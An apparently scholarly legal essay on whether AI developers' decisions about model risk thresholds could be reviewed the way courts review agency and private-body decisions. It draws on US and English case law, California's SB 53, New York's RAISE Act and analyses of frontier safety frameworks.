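To show that review improves results, a researcher would have to know what would have happened without it. Coglianese (2002), in *Empirical Analysis and Administrative Law*, explains that random assignment would be the best practical way to find out, but that a legal system that promises equal treatment can seldom choose by lottery which decisions to review. Researchers therefore compare different periods or groups, which may also differ in other ways.

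Coglianese's example of negotiated rulemaking shows why plausible arguments about procedure need testing. In negotiated rulemaking, an agency works out a rule with the affected groups before proposing it. Supporters expected this to save time and prevent lawsuits. According to Coglianese, negotiated rules took just as long as other rules, and opponents challenged them in court more often.

Pierce describes a case in which safety regulation seems to have worked without judicial review. In the mid-nineteenth century, steamboat boilers often exploded and killed many passengers. In 1852 Congress created a board of inspectors that could set rules for boilers and license the people who ran them. The board had to state reasons for its actions, but no federal court could review them. Pierce, drawing on Mashaw's research, credits the board with doing everything needed to reduce the explosions within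 five years.

One successful board does not show that judicial review is unnecessary. The inspectors dealt with a common, highly visible kind of accident, so they could learn quickly whether their rules worked. A developer that underestimates how well its model could help someone make a biological weapon may get no such feedback. If no attack follows, the developer may have judged the model correctly or may have been lucky.

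For the same reason, a well-explained threshold call may not be a safe one. A developer could discuss every test result, answer every critic and still release a dangerous model because all its tests missed the same ability. A badly explained decision can also be correct, and NHTSA may have been right about detachable seatbelts. Hard-look review is best at finding errors that show up in the record, such as an ignored test result or a contradiction. It is much less useful when everyone involved has made the same mistake.

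However, a threshold call includes a prediction that people can check without waiting for a disaster. If a developer finds that a model cannot do something, later testing may show that it can. A legislature could excuse a single wrong prediction, as courts generally do for agencies. It could still require developers to keep testing released models and report how often they reverse a finding that a model was below a threshold. Those reports would give a reviewer some evidence of whether the developer's judgments were accurate, and not only well explained.

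## Have courts reviewed private bodies in this way?

US and English courts have applied tests much like the arbitrary-and-capricious standard to insurers, accreditors, hospitals, employers and a private takeover regulator. Because none of these bodies was a government agency, judges had to explain why they could review their decisions at all, and why they should defer to them instead of deciding the matter themselves.

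### What justifies deference

Courts have given four main reasons for deferring to agencies. Congress assigned the decision to the agency, its staff know the subject, its leaders answer to an elected president, and its procedures let affected people object in advance. The Supreme Court has changed its mind about how much deference these reasons justify. In *Chevron* (1984), it relied on expertise and political accountability when it told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In *United States v. Mead* (2001), it largely reserved this deference for decisions that agencies reached through fairly formal procedures. It abandoned the *Chevron* rule in *Loper Bright* (2024), holding that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. But the Court also said there that the APA calls for deferential review of an agency's fact-finding and policy choices, and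 a judgment about a risk threshold is closer to those than to interpreting a statute.

An AI developer can claim expertise, perhaps more convincingly than most agencies, because it built the model. Its claim to the other three grounds is much weaker. Voters do not choose its executives, and no legislature asked it to decide how much biological risk the public should bear. California lets developers set thresholds, but that does not entrust them with a public decision. A developer could strengthen its case by publishing a draft finding and answering objections before releasing a model, but it does not have to.

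Expertise alone supports less deference than the four grounds together. An expert developer could probably find the right answer, but it may not have weighed the risk on the public's behalf. Courts that defer to private bodies have usually had another basis for doing so, such as a contract or the body's role in a government program.

### Benefit plans

Many American workers get disability insurance or severance pay through an employer's benefit plan. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) lets them sue if the plan's administrator, often the employer or an insurance company, denies a claim. The statute does not specify how closely a court should review the denial.

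The Supreme Court settled this question in a dispute over severance pay. In 1980 the tire company Firestone sold five plastics plants, and the buyer rehired most of the roughly 500 salaried employees in the same jobs. Six of them asked Firestone for the severance pay it had promised to workers released in a "reduction in workforce". Firestone, which ran the plan and paid the benefits itself, replied that the sale did not count as a reduction in workforce.

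Most federal courts at the time reviewed such refusals under an arbitrary-and-capricious standard borrowed from labor law. O'Connor (1989) rejected this approach in *Firestone Tire & Rubber Company v. Bruch*. Judges had adopted the standard in labor cases partly to give themselves a basis for hearing the suits, and ERISA made that unnecessary by authorizing suits directly. She relied instead on trust law, under which a court defers to a trustee when the trust document gives the trustee discretion. A court must therefore decide a benefits claim afresh unless the plan gives the administrator discretion to decide who is eligible or to interpret the plan's terms. Firestone's plan gave no such discretion, so the company got no deference.

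Under this rule, an employer can obtain deference by adding a sentence to its plan. A developer whose safety framework reserves the right to make a "holistic judgment" might hope for similar treatment. But a worker receives the plan as part of a job and can enforce it in court, whereas the public has no such agreement with the developer.

The insurer MetLife had discretion under a disability plan for Sears employees. It paid benefits for two years to Wanda Glenn, a Sears employee with serious heart disease, and sent her to a law firm that helped her apply for federal Social Security benefits. An administrative judge found that she could not do any job that existed in significant numbers. Three-quarters of the resulting back payment went to MetLife and the rest to the lawyers. MetLife then decided that Glenn could do full-time sedentary work and refused to extend her benefits.

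A federal appeals court set the refusal aside. The Supreme Court upheld that ruling in *Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Glenn* (2008), which FindLaw reproduces. The appeals court had relied on a combination of circumstances. MetLife:

- had a financial interest, because it both judged the claims and paid them;
- did not reconcile its finding with the Social Security finding;
- emphasized one doctor's report over more detailed reports that pointed the other way;
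- did not give its own experts all the doctors' reports; and
- ignored evidence that stress made Glenn's condition worse.

Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the Court, saw nothing improper in this reasoning. He kept the deferential standard and treated the financial interest as one factor among several, comparing this approach to administrative law and citing *Overton Park*. The other faults the appeals court listed could easily have come from an opinion about an agency, and the court found them without deciding for itself whether Glenn could work. A reviewer might similarly fault a developer's decision about whether a model crosses a risk threshold without testing the model. But the judges had a single patient's file to read, and the evidence about a new AI model is likely to be longer and less familiar.

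ERISA also requires administrators to give specific written reasons for denying a claim and to offer a "full and fair review" of the denial. When a plan gives the administrator discretion, courts generally consider only the evidence the administrator had at the time, although they may allow more evidence about a conflict of interest. Many courts also refuse to consider reasons that the administrator first gives in court. In *Harlick v. Blue Shield of California* (2012), Blue Shield refused to pay for residential treatment of anorexia because the plan did not cover that kind of care. In court it added that the treatment had not been medically necessary. The federal appeals court in San Francisco would not consider this argument because Blue Shield had not made it while handling the claim, and ruled for the patient.

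That result was harsher than *Chenery*, which let the SEC try again with better reasons. Other courts have instead sent benefit claims back to the administrator. ERISA cases show that private companies can work under something like the contemporaneous-reasons rule, at least where a statute requires them to state their reasons.

### Accreditors

Private accreditors decide whether colleges and trade schools meet professional standards. Students can generally get federal loans and grants only at accredited schools, so losing accreditation can put a school out of business. Because accreditors are private, neither the APA nor the constitutional right to due process binds them. Several federal appeals courts have instead recognized a common-law (judge-made) duty to use fair procedures.

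The leading recent case concerned a massage school in Springfield, Missouri. Over almost two years, its accreditor inspected it twice and put it on probation twice. Eight of the school's 16 administrative employees had worked there for less than a year, and new managers kept leaving. In 2012 the accreditor voted 12–0 not to renew the school's accreditation. The school sued. After hearing four days of evidence, the trial judge concluded that the owner's long presence provided enough continuity, awarded the school $429,016.62, and ordered the accreditor to reinstate it.

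In *Professional Massage Training Center, Inc. v. Accreditation Alliance of Career Schools & Colleges*, the federal appeals court in Richmond reversed, ruling that the trial judge had in effect redone the accreditation. Wilkinson (2015) explained that accreditors owe a duty of fairness because Congress gave them power over access to student aid and because they hold "life and death power" over schools. But a court should ask only whether the decision was arbitrary or unreasonable and whether substantial evidence supported it, based on the record the accreditor had at the time. The accreditor must also give its reasons in writing. The duty did not depend on a contract. FindLaw reports that the school's separate contract claim failed because the two sides had no contract.

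The trial judge had also complained that the accreditor's standards were too vague, requiring, for example, a "sufficient" number of managers without giving a figure. Wilkinson thought this flexibility was reasonable because the accreditor dealt with nearly 750 schools of many kinds. A developer could defend words such as "meaningful" in the same way, since it cannot predict what its next model will do. But vague standards are harder to accept from a developer, because it is judging its own product, while the accreditor was judging other people's schools.

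Deference to accreditors also depends on their impartiality. The same court kept the deferential standard for a beauty school's accreditor because a commissioner's supposed financial interest was only speculative, according to Justia's *Wards Corner Beauty Academy v. National Accrediting Commission of Career Arts & Sciences* (2019).

Not every court has endorsed this borrowing from administrative law. In *William Loveland College v. Distance Education Accrediting Commission* (2019), the D.C. Circuit left the question open because the college had not disputed the point. The college lost because it sued before completing the accreditor's own process.

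### Hospitals and professional associations

Some state courts have applied a similar duty to private bodies that control access to a profession. In *Greisman v. Newcomb Hospital* (1963), a New Jersey hospital refused to consider an osteopath for its staff because he had not attended a school approved by the American Medical Association and did not belong to the county medical society. The state's supreme court ordered the hospital to consider him. It reasoned that the hospital, the only one in the area, held its power over staff appointments in trust for the public.

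The California Supreme Court used a test closer to hard-look review in *Pinsker v. Pacific Coast Society of Orthodontists* (1974), when an orthodontist challenged his exclusion from a professional society. It required such a decision to be "both substantively rational and procedurally fair". The court extended the duty to MetLife in *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life Insurance Co.* (2000), after the company dropped an obstetrician from its lists of preferred doctors under a contract that let it do so without giving a reason. By four votes to three, the judges held that the doctor could still claim a fair procedure if MetLife was powerful enough that removal would seriously impair an ordinary doctor's ability to practice in the area.

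Courts in many other states ask only whether a hospital followed its own bylaws, and some barely review its staffing decisions.

### Contractual discretion in England

English judges have gone further in bringing administrative law into private contracts. The main case began in May 2009, when Renford Braganza, the chief engineer of a BP oil tanker, disappeared in the mid-Atlantic. His employment contract provided a death benefit unless, "in the opinion of the Company or its insurers", the death resulted from his own wilful act. BP decided that he had probably killed himself and refused to pay his widow.

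The UK Supreme Court ruled for her by three votes to two. Hale (2015), in *Braganza v BP Shipping Limited and another*, compared the company to a public authority because in both cases someone other than the court has the power to decide. She therefore applied the *Wednesbury* test, which English courts had developed for public bodies in the 1940s. A decision-maker must consider what is obviously relevant, ignore what is irrelevant, and not reach a result so unreasonable that no reasonable decision-maker could have reached it. The first requirement closely resembles the *State Farm* rule about important aspects of a problem. Lady Hale thought examining the process was safer than examining only the result, because a judge who looks only at the result may end up making the decision.

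BP had investigated the disappearance for about four months, but its purpose was to find out whether its safety systems needed improvement. The manager who refused the benefit relied on the investigators' report and made no inquiries of his own. Lady Hale thought he should have asked whether the evidence was strong enough to overcome the inherent improbability of suicide. Braganza was planning engine work that depended on the weather, which gave him a good reason to go on deck, but the manager had not considered this. Nobody had asked Braganza's widow about emails suggesting that he was worried. BP had conceded that she should get the benefit if its opinion was unreasonable, so the court did not send the decision back to BP.

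A developer could make a similar mistake by basing a threshold determination on tests its engineers designed to improve a product. Those tests might be excellent for that purpose and still omit the most dangerous uses.

The judges disagreed much more about the evidence than about the test, as the justices had in *State Farm*. Lord Neuberger, dissenting, thought BP's reasons together could justify its finding, according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment*. Lady Hale warned that courts might expect less of most private decision-makers than of a modern state. Varuhas (2017) explains in *Judicial Review beyond Administrative Law* that the limits on a contractual discretion vary with the context.

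Later courts have mostly read *Braganza* narrowly. Travers Smith's *Braganza 10 years on* describes their response as "lukewarm", at least for contracts between businesses. Courts do not apply the duty to an absolute right, such as a bank's right to demand repayment of a loan. In a dispute between Lehman Brothers and ExxonMobil over a $250 million financing deal, the judge refused to examine the decision-making process in the way Lady Hale had, although Lehman still succeeded in overturning most of ExxonMobil's valuation. In 2025, a court held that a lender forcing a sale did not have to balance its own interests against the borrower's.

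Illsley (2022) argues that when a contract gives one party power only to find or evaluate facts, the law imposes the *Braganza* duty whatever the parties intended. A developer's judgment about whether a model crosses a risk threshold fits that description quite well. In *Supreme Court clarifies the limits on contractual discretion*, the law firm RPC expected challengers to ask what material the decision-maker had at the time, much as they do under the record rule. But *Braganza* limits a power that affects the other party's rights under a contract. A developer usually needs no contract to release its own model, and a court might well treat the release as an absolute right.

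### The Takeover Panel

English courts can also review some private bodies without relying on a contract. In the 1980s the Panel on Take-overs and Mergers wrote and enforced the rules for company takeovers in London, although no statute had created it. Datafin complained that a rival bidder, Norton Opax, had broken those rules by acting together with others, but the Panel dismissed the complaint.

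In *R v Panel on Takeovers and Mergers ex parte Datafin plc* (1987), the Court of Appeal held that it could review the Panel's decision but found no reason to disturb it. The Panel said its power came from the consent of the firms it regulated. The judges disagreed, because the Panel was part of a government system for regulating finance and statutory penalties supported its rulings. The legal scholar Barnett explains that a government department could have done the same job if the Panel had not existed. Later judges have looked for a sufficient "public element". Administrative Law Matters' *Datafin Redux* reports that one of them conceded this test was very broad and perhaps question-begging.

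Sir John Donaldson, who presided, expected courts to let the Panel's decisions take effect and to correct errors afterward, since thousands of investors would already have traded in reliance on them. This approach might work for a developer that runs its model on its own servers and can add safeguards later. It would work poorly for a developer that lets anyone download the model, because nobody can reliably recall the copies.

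A year later, Guinness challenged the Panel's refusal to postpone a hearing about its takeover of another drinks company, and lost. Donaldson (1988), in *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Guinness Plc*, wrote that relevant factors were "a difficult concept" because the Panel made and interpreted its own rules, and so decided for itself what was relevant. A court could therefore seldom say that the Panel had considered the wrong things. He preferred to ask more generally whether something had gone wrong seriously enough to require a court to intervene.

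A reviewer would have the same difficulty with a developer that writes, interprets and applies its own framework. Unlike the Panel, however, the developer does not regulate other firms. Deciding whether a hazardous product is safe enough for the public can be a government function, as it is for new medicines, but drug companies do not become public bodies by assessing the safety of their own products.

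### Why directors do not have to give reasons

Shareholders who challenge a company's decisions in court usually get a less searching review than Glenn or Braganza's widow did. Under the business judgment rule, US courts presume that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information, and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless the challenger rebuts this presumption, a court will generally uphold any decision that could have had a rational business purpose.

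In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder sued the directors of the Chicago Cubs for refusing to install lights, although 19 of the 20 major-league baseball teams were playing night games. He claimed that the team's president, Philip Wrigley, opposed lights only because he thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the neighborhood. An Illinois appeals court dismissed the suit. It suggested that a declining neighborhood might reduce the ballpark's value in the long run, but did not require the directors to show that they had decided for that reason. Under *Chenery*, a court could not have upheld an agency's decision for a reason the agency had not given.

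Corporate directors have to inform themselves before they make a decision. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found that directors had been grossly negligent when they approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting. But the court examined what the directors had learned before they voted, and did not require them to publish an explanation. The next year Delaware allowed companies to protect their directors from paying damages for such carelessness.

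The rule makes sense for shareholders, who chose to invest, can usually sell, and want directors to take some risks. Those reasons don't apply to people whom a company's product might kill. But if a shareholder sued today over a decision about a risk threshold, a US court would probably start with this rule, not *State Farm*.

### Could the public bring such a claim?

The challengers of these private bodies had all lost, or stood to lose, something that set them apart from the general public. Glenn lost disability benefits, the massage school lost access to federal money, and Datafin faced a rival bid. Judges could also base their review on a contract, a statute, or the body's power over a profession or market. Someone who merely lives with the risk that an AI model will help a terrorist would have trouble showing either a distinct stake or a basis for review.

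A developer's customers have contracts with it, but they are not usually the people most at risk, and many of them would prefer fewer safeguards. If a large developer breaks its framework, California leaves it to the state's attorney general to seek penalties. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Delaware law therefore requires their directors to consider the people their business affects, but under the same law this requirement does not create a duty to those people.

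The common-law duty of fair procedure protects people whom a powerful body shuts out, so it might help the wrong people. If a developer refused a security company access to a restricted model that it could not work without, the company might have a better argument than a member of the public who thought the developer had released the model too freely. No court has accepted either argument.

*Datafin* comes closest to the public's complaint, because Datafin objected that the Panel had been too lenient with another party. Datafin could complain because it was competing with that party to take over the same company, and the court could review the decision because the Panel was regulating a market. A legislature could create a comparable relationship by giving a regulator or an affected group the right to demand a developer's reasons. These cases give judges little basis for creating such a relationship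 themselves on behalf of everyone who shares the risk.

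## Where would the relevant factors come from without a statute?

A federal agency finds most of its relevant factors in the statute it administers. Congress had told NHTSA to meet the need for car safety, so the judges in *State Farm* could fault the agency for overlooking airbags. Congress has given AI developers no such instructions for deciding whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. A reviewer would need another source of factors to compare the decision with.

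### "No law to apply"

Courts have a similar problem when a statute gives an agency almost unlimited discretion. The APA excludes from review any action "committed to agency discretion by law". In *Overton Park*, the Supreme Court called this a very narrow exception for statutes so broad that a court has "no law to apply". The exception did not cover Volpe's approval of the highway, because Congress had told him when he could build through a park.

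The Court explained the exception more fully in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners facing lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas asked the FDA to intervene. The FDA had approved the drugs for medical use but not for executions, and the prisoners feared that untrained staff would cause them a slow and painful death. The agency refused, partly because it claimed discretion over which violations to pursue.

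The Supreme Court held that it could not review the refusal. If a statute supplies no "meaningful standard", a judge cannot tell whether an agency has abused its discretion. The Court also presumed that refusals to enforce the law are unreviewable, because agencies must ration their staff and money and usually coerce nobody when they do not act. Congress can overcome this presumption by giving the agency guidelines. For example, a labor law required the Secretary of Labor to investigate complaints about union elections and sue if he found probable cause, and the Court had allowed review of his refusal to sue.

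The prisoners also cited a policy statement in which the FDA called itself "obligated" to investigate some unapproved uses of drugs. The justices found the statement "singularly unhelpful" because its wording was vague, the FDA had attached it to a rule it never adopted, and the FDA had claimed unreviewable discretion over enforcement in another rule. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who had written *Overton Park*, agreed that the prisoners should lose but thought courts should review refusals to enforce deferentially. He thought the FDA had given a good enough reason for its refusal, which was that it reserved enforcement for more serious dangers.

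A developer's release of a model is an affirmative act, like Volpe's approval of the highway. A finding that the model is below a threshold looks more like the FDA's refusal, since the developer declines to apply its stricter rules to itself. But the main argument against reviewing such refusals, that the FDA could not pursue every misused drug in the country, is weak here because a developer releases a limited number of major models and has usually promised to assess them.

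The missing standard is therefore the bigger obstacle. A useful source of factors would have to bind the developer and be specific enough to judge its decisions against, and the developer should not be able to change it alone. The table compares the main candidates as of December 2026, including two state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

| Source | Does it bind the developer? | Is it specific enough? | Can the developer change it alone? |
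|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own framework | Only if a law or contract makes it binding | Sometimes, but most are vague | Yes |
| SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | It names dangers and topics but sets no capability thresholds | No, but the developer can change the framework that the law enforces |
| RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Much like SB 53, though a state office can add rules | No, with the same gap |
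| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The Act does; signing the code is voluntary | More so on process than on how much risk is acceptable | No |
| Technical standards and peer practice | Not by themselves | Still immature | No, but developers help to shape them |
| Contracts and corporate charters | Yes, but few outsiders can enforce them | Contracts can be; charters are usually broad | Usually not |

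### Holding a decision-maker to its own rules

The closest legal parallel to judging a developer by its own framework is the Accardi doctrine, which requires agencies to follow their own rules. It comes from *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954).

Joseph Accardi, an Italian, had entered the United States from Canada in 1932 without a visa. He admitted that he could be deported but asked the government to suspend his deportation, which the law left to the Attorney General's discretion. The Attorney General's own regulations required the Board of Immigration Appeals to use its own judgment in such cases. While Accardi's appeal was before the Board, the Attorney General announced that he planned to deport certain "unsavory characters". Accardi claimed that officials had circulated a confidential list of a hundred names, including his, to the Board. The Board then rejected his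 appeal.

The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that Accardi should have a chance to prove his claim, because the Attorney General had chosen to give the Board this power and could not dictate its decision while the regulations remained in force. Justice Robert Jackson wrote for the dissenters that the Board was the Attorney General's own creation, and that the relief was an act of mercy to which nobody had a legal right. After a hearing, the trial judge ruled against Accardi, finding that the Board's members had decided freely, and the Supreme Court upheld that finding in *Shaughnessy v. United States ex rel. Accardi* (1955).

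If a developer's chief executive told its safety committee to find that a model was below a threshold, this would resemble what Accardi alleged, but it might not break the company's rules. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and leadership can decide without it. Accardi had a case because the Attorney General had delegated the power to decide to somebody else.

Courts sometimes enforce less formal documents too. In *Paul v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington held the agency to an internal handbook. Ryan Paul, a cargo pilot, was in Vietnam when his airline told him to report for a drug test in Seattle the same day. The airline recorded a refusal, which barred him from flying until he completed an evaluation and got a new medical certificate. The agency admitted it had not checked whether he had really refused.

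The judges found that the handbook could plausibly be read to require a check, and they adopted that reading because leaving the decision entirely to a private employer would raise serious constitutional doubts. But they said that such documents bind an agency only in limited circumstances, usually when they affect individual rights. One judge agreed with sending the case back but objected that the handbook did not really support his colleagues' reading. A court would have less reason to read a vague AI framework so generously if there were no constitutional problem to avoid.

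The doctrine also does not apply to private companies. In *Wilkinson v. Legal Services Corp* (1998), the federal trial court in Washington traced it to government agencies' constitutional duty to follow the law. A private developer has no such duty to obey its own policies, so a statute or a contract would have to create one.

Developers may still have reasons to want binding rules. Mastrodimos (2023) argues in the Stanford Law Review that agencies set deadlines for themselves partly to make their policies harder to reverse and partly to convince others that they mean what they say. A developer might likewise want to reassure its employees or discourage future executives from cutting corners. But strict enforcement, like the change-in-position doctrine, also gives a company a reason to promise less.

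### How vague are the frameworks?

Most frameworks promise little that a reviewer could check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues from the non-profit SaferAI scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion.

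The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best competitor's practice on each criterion would have scored 51%. The gap between the typical company and this "peer ceiling" varied by subject.

| Subject | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
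| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

The last row matters most for decisions about thresholds because it covers how much risk a company will accept and how it measures that risk. Even a framework assembled from the best existing practices would score only 28%. No company reached 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. For important steps such as pausing development, most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who would make the final decision.

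The scores measure whether a company has written down a commitment, not whether the commitment is wise or whether the company keeps it. A careful developer with a short policy would score badly. The benchmark is also demanding for a young industry, and it comes from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, helped write the scoring study. A different benchmark would produce different percentages, but "as appropriate" would probably still not give a reviewer a standard to apply.

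A reviewer can still check a developer's reasoning when the framework is vaguely worded. If the framework requires a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, the reviewer can object when the developer ignored some of it, but cannot easily find that the developer drew the line in the wrong place.

### California and New York

SB 53 turns a developer's framework into a legal obligation. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model, or started to, using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, such a developer must:

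- write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets and assesses capability thresholds and how it uses outside evaluators;
- publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, and their results, no later than it deploys a new model;
- regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury; and
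- review the framework every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for violations, and the maximum penalty is $1 million each. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework is still legally unclear. OpenAI, for example, has denied an accusation that it broke the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

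The California legislature supplied some factors in SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A developer whose framework ignored loss of control would therefore have missed a factor the legislature considered important.

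But the law only requires the developer to describe "how" it approaches its thresholds. It does not specify how capable a model must be to cross one, or how strong the evidence must be. A developer could set a high threshold, follow its framework exactly, and still comply with the law.

Another part of SB 53 comes closer to a review of reasoning. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of their models, unless the statement was made in good faith and "was reasonable under the circumstances". If a developer wrongly announced that a model posed no such risk, a court might have to examine the basis for the claim. This could discourage careless findings, but it would do little about a developer that published a true but very short summary.

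New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then amended it to follow California's law more closely. The New York State Senate's text uses the same formula, requiring large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework.

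Some of New York's rules are stricter. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) explains that developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original penalties were ten times higher, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The act gives private individuals no right to sue.

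The most useful difference for reviewing threshold calls may be a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The office can issue regulations, including additional reporting or publication requirements "to facilitate safety and transparency". It might be able to require developers to explain how they weighed conflicting test results, but it is less clear that it could tell them what level of risk is too high, because the act leaves developers to set their own thresholds.

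Federal policy could weaken both laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order does not cancel a state law by itself, but SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency.

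### The European code

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A developer can show that it complies by signing a code of practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk. A developer that doesn't sign the code must still obey the Act.

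The code makes the European system more useful to a reviewer than SB 53 in one respect, because a public body receives the framework and can compare it with requirements the developer did not write. But within those requirements, signatories still decide how much risk is acceptable, so the AI Office could more easily object to a missing analysis than to a lenient risk threshold.

The laws have already changed what developers write, as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework shows. According to CIO Dive, OpenAI said the document would keep evolving and draw on national and international standards. A company may therefore have several documents describing how it manages the same risks. If they conflicted, a reviewer would first have to decide which one governed the decision.

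### Standards, contracts and charters

Technical standards could supply some of the relevant factors. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but it does not name a standard that the developer has to meet.

Peer practice is available sooner. If most developers give outside experts access to a model before release, a reviewer could ask why one company did not. But a whole industry can have the same weakness, and even the developers that do best on risk analysis do poorly. Using peer practice as the standard also gives companies a reason not to be the first to adopt an expensive safeguard, because others might then have to match it.

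A contract can be much more precise. A large customer could require particular tests and written reasons for any decision about a threshold, and the developer could not drop those terms unilaterally. But the customer would choose terms to protect itself, not the public, and it could agree to waive them.

Corporate charters are too broad to supply useful factors. OpenAI's mission of benefiting all of humanity gives a reviewer little help in deciding whether a particular biology test was good enough. It resembles a statute with "no law to apply" because almost any decision could be consistent with it.

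### When a developer rewrites its own rules

A developer can substantially change its own safety framework by itself. The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

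A serious argument for such a change is that if one careful company stops while less careful ones continue, the world may get the same dangerous technology from worse developers. The careful company would then lose its influence without making anybody safer. The obvious objection is that companies are most tempted to cut corners when competition is close, so a promise to pause that no longer applies in a close race gives the least protection just when people need it.

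The change-in-position doctrine would require a developer only to acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, not to choose between these arguments. Anthropic would mainly have to explain what had changed. If it had decided that inadequate safeguards were less dangerous than it once thought, it would need evidence about the models. If it still considered them just as dangerous but believed that pausing alone would not help, it would need evidence about competitors. It would also have to consider people who had relied on the pledge, such as employees who joined because of it or legislators who saw less need for strict rules. A general statement that the industry had become more competitive would not address most of these points.

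California already requires part of this explanation. SB 53 was in force when Anthropic made the change, so a material modification required a published justification within 30 days. But the law does not specify what the justification must contain, and it gives nobody the power to reject a weak one. Because the explanation can follow the change, a developer could also relax its framework, release a model, and publish the new framework afterward. The summary that must accompany a new model might reveal the change, but only if it was detailed enough.

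Before Anthropic's revision, Stelling and colleagues had already found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders could not easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. The *Accardi* principle would not prevent either kind of change, because it requires the Attorney General to follow his regulations only while they are in force, and he can repeal them. An agency usually must follow a public procedure to repeal a regulation, but a company can rewrite its policy in private.

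### Is a competitor's release a proper factor?

Whether a competitor's release would be an improper factor, in the *State Farm* sense, depends on what the developer is deciding.

Whether a rival sells a similar product should have little bearing on what a model can do. A model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus has that ability either way. But many thresholds compare what people can do with the model to what they could do without it. If the comparison includes other AI models, every new release makes the next one look less dangerous. OpenAI avoids this in biology by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021.

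SB 53 has a similar safeguard. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can get in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", meaning a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore argue that the exclusion applies because a textbook contains the same instructions, but not because a competitor's chatbot provides them.

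Competitors are more relevant when a developer decides what to do about a dangerous capability. If criminals can already use an equally capable model with no safeguards, holding back another one may prevent little additional harm. A developer could reasonably consider this, but it would need evidence that the rival model was as capable and as easy to misuse. A second dangerous model can still increase the harm, for example by reaching more people or helping with a step where the first one fails.

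The effect on the industry is harder to deal with. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards overall. For example, company A could relax its safeguards because of company B, which could then cite company A to relax its own. Each decision might look reasonable by itself, so a reviewer who examined one release at a time could approve every step.

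Lost revenue is a different consideration from the harm a rival has already made possible. A reviewer need not bar developers from considering money, since even NHTSA could weigh costs. But a developer that released a model to protect its market share should not be able to describe that decision as a finding about risk. If the developer's framework permits either consideration, a reviewer applying only that framework could not call it improper, and could only check whether the developer had met its own conditions. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows it to adjust safeguards in response to a rival on certain conditions.

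### What a legislature could specify

A legislature that wanted stricter review would have to write some of the factors itself. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, an analysis of how laws should identify the most advanced models, compares setting a definition by statute with leaving it to a regulator, and the same tradeoffs would apply to the factors. A statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court, but is slow to amend. A regulator can update its rules more easily and usually knows more about the technology. Lawmakers can combine the two by putting a broad definition in the statute and letting an agency fill in the details.

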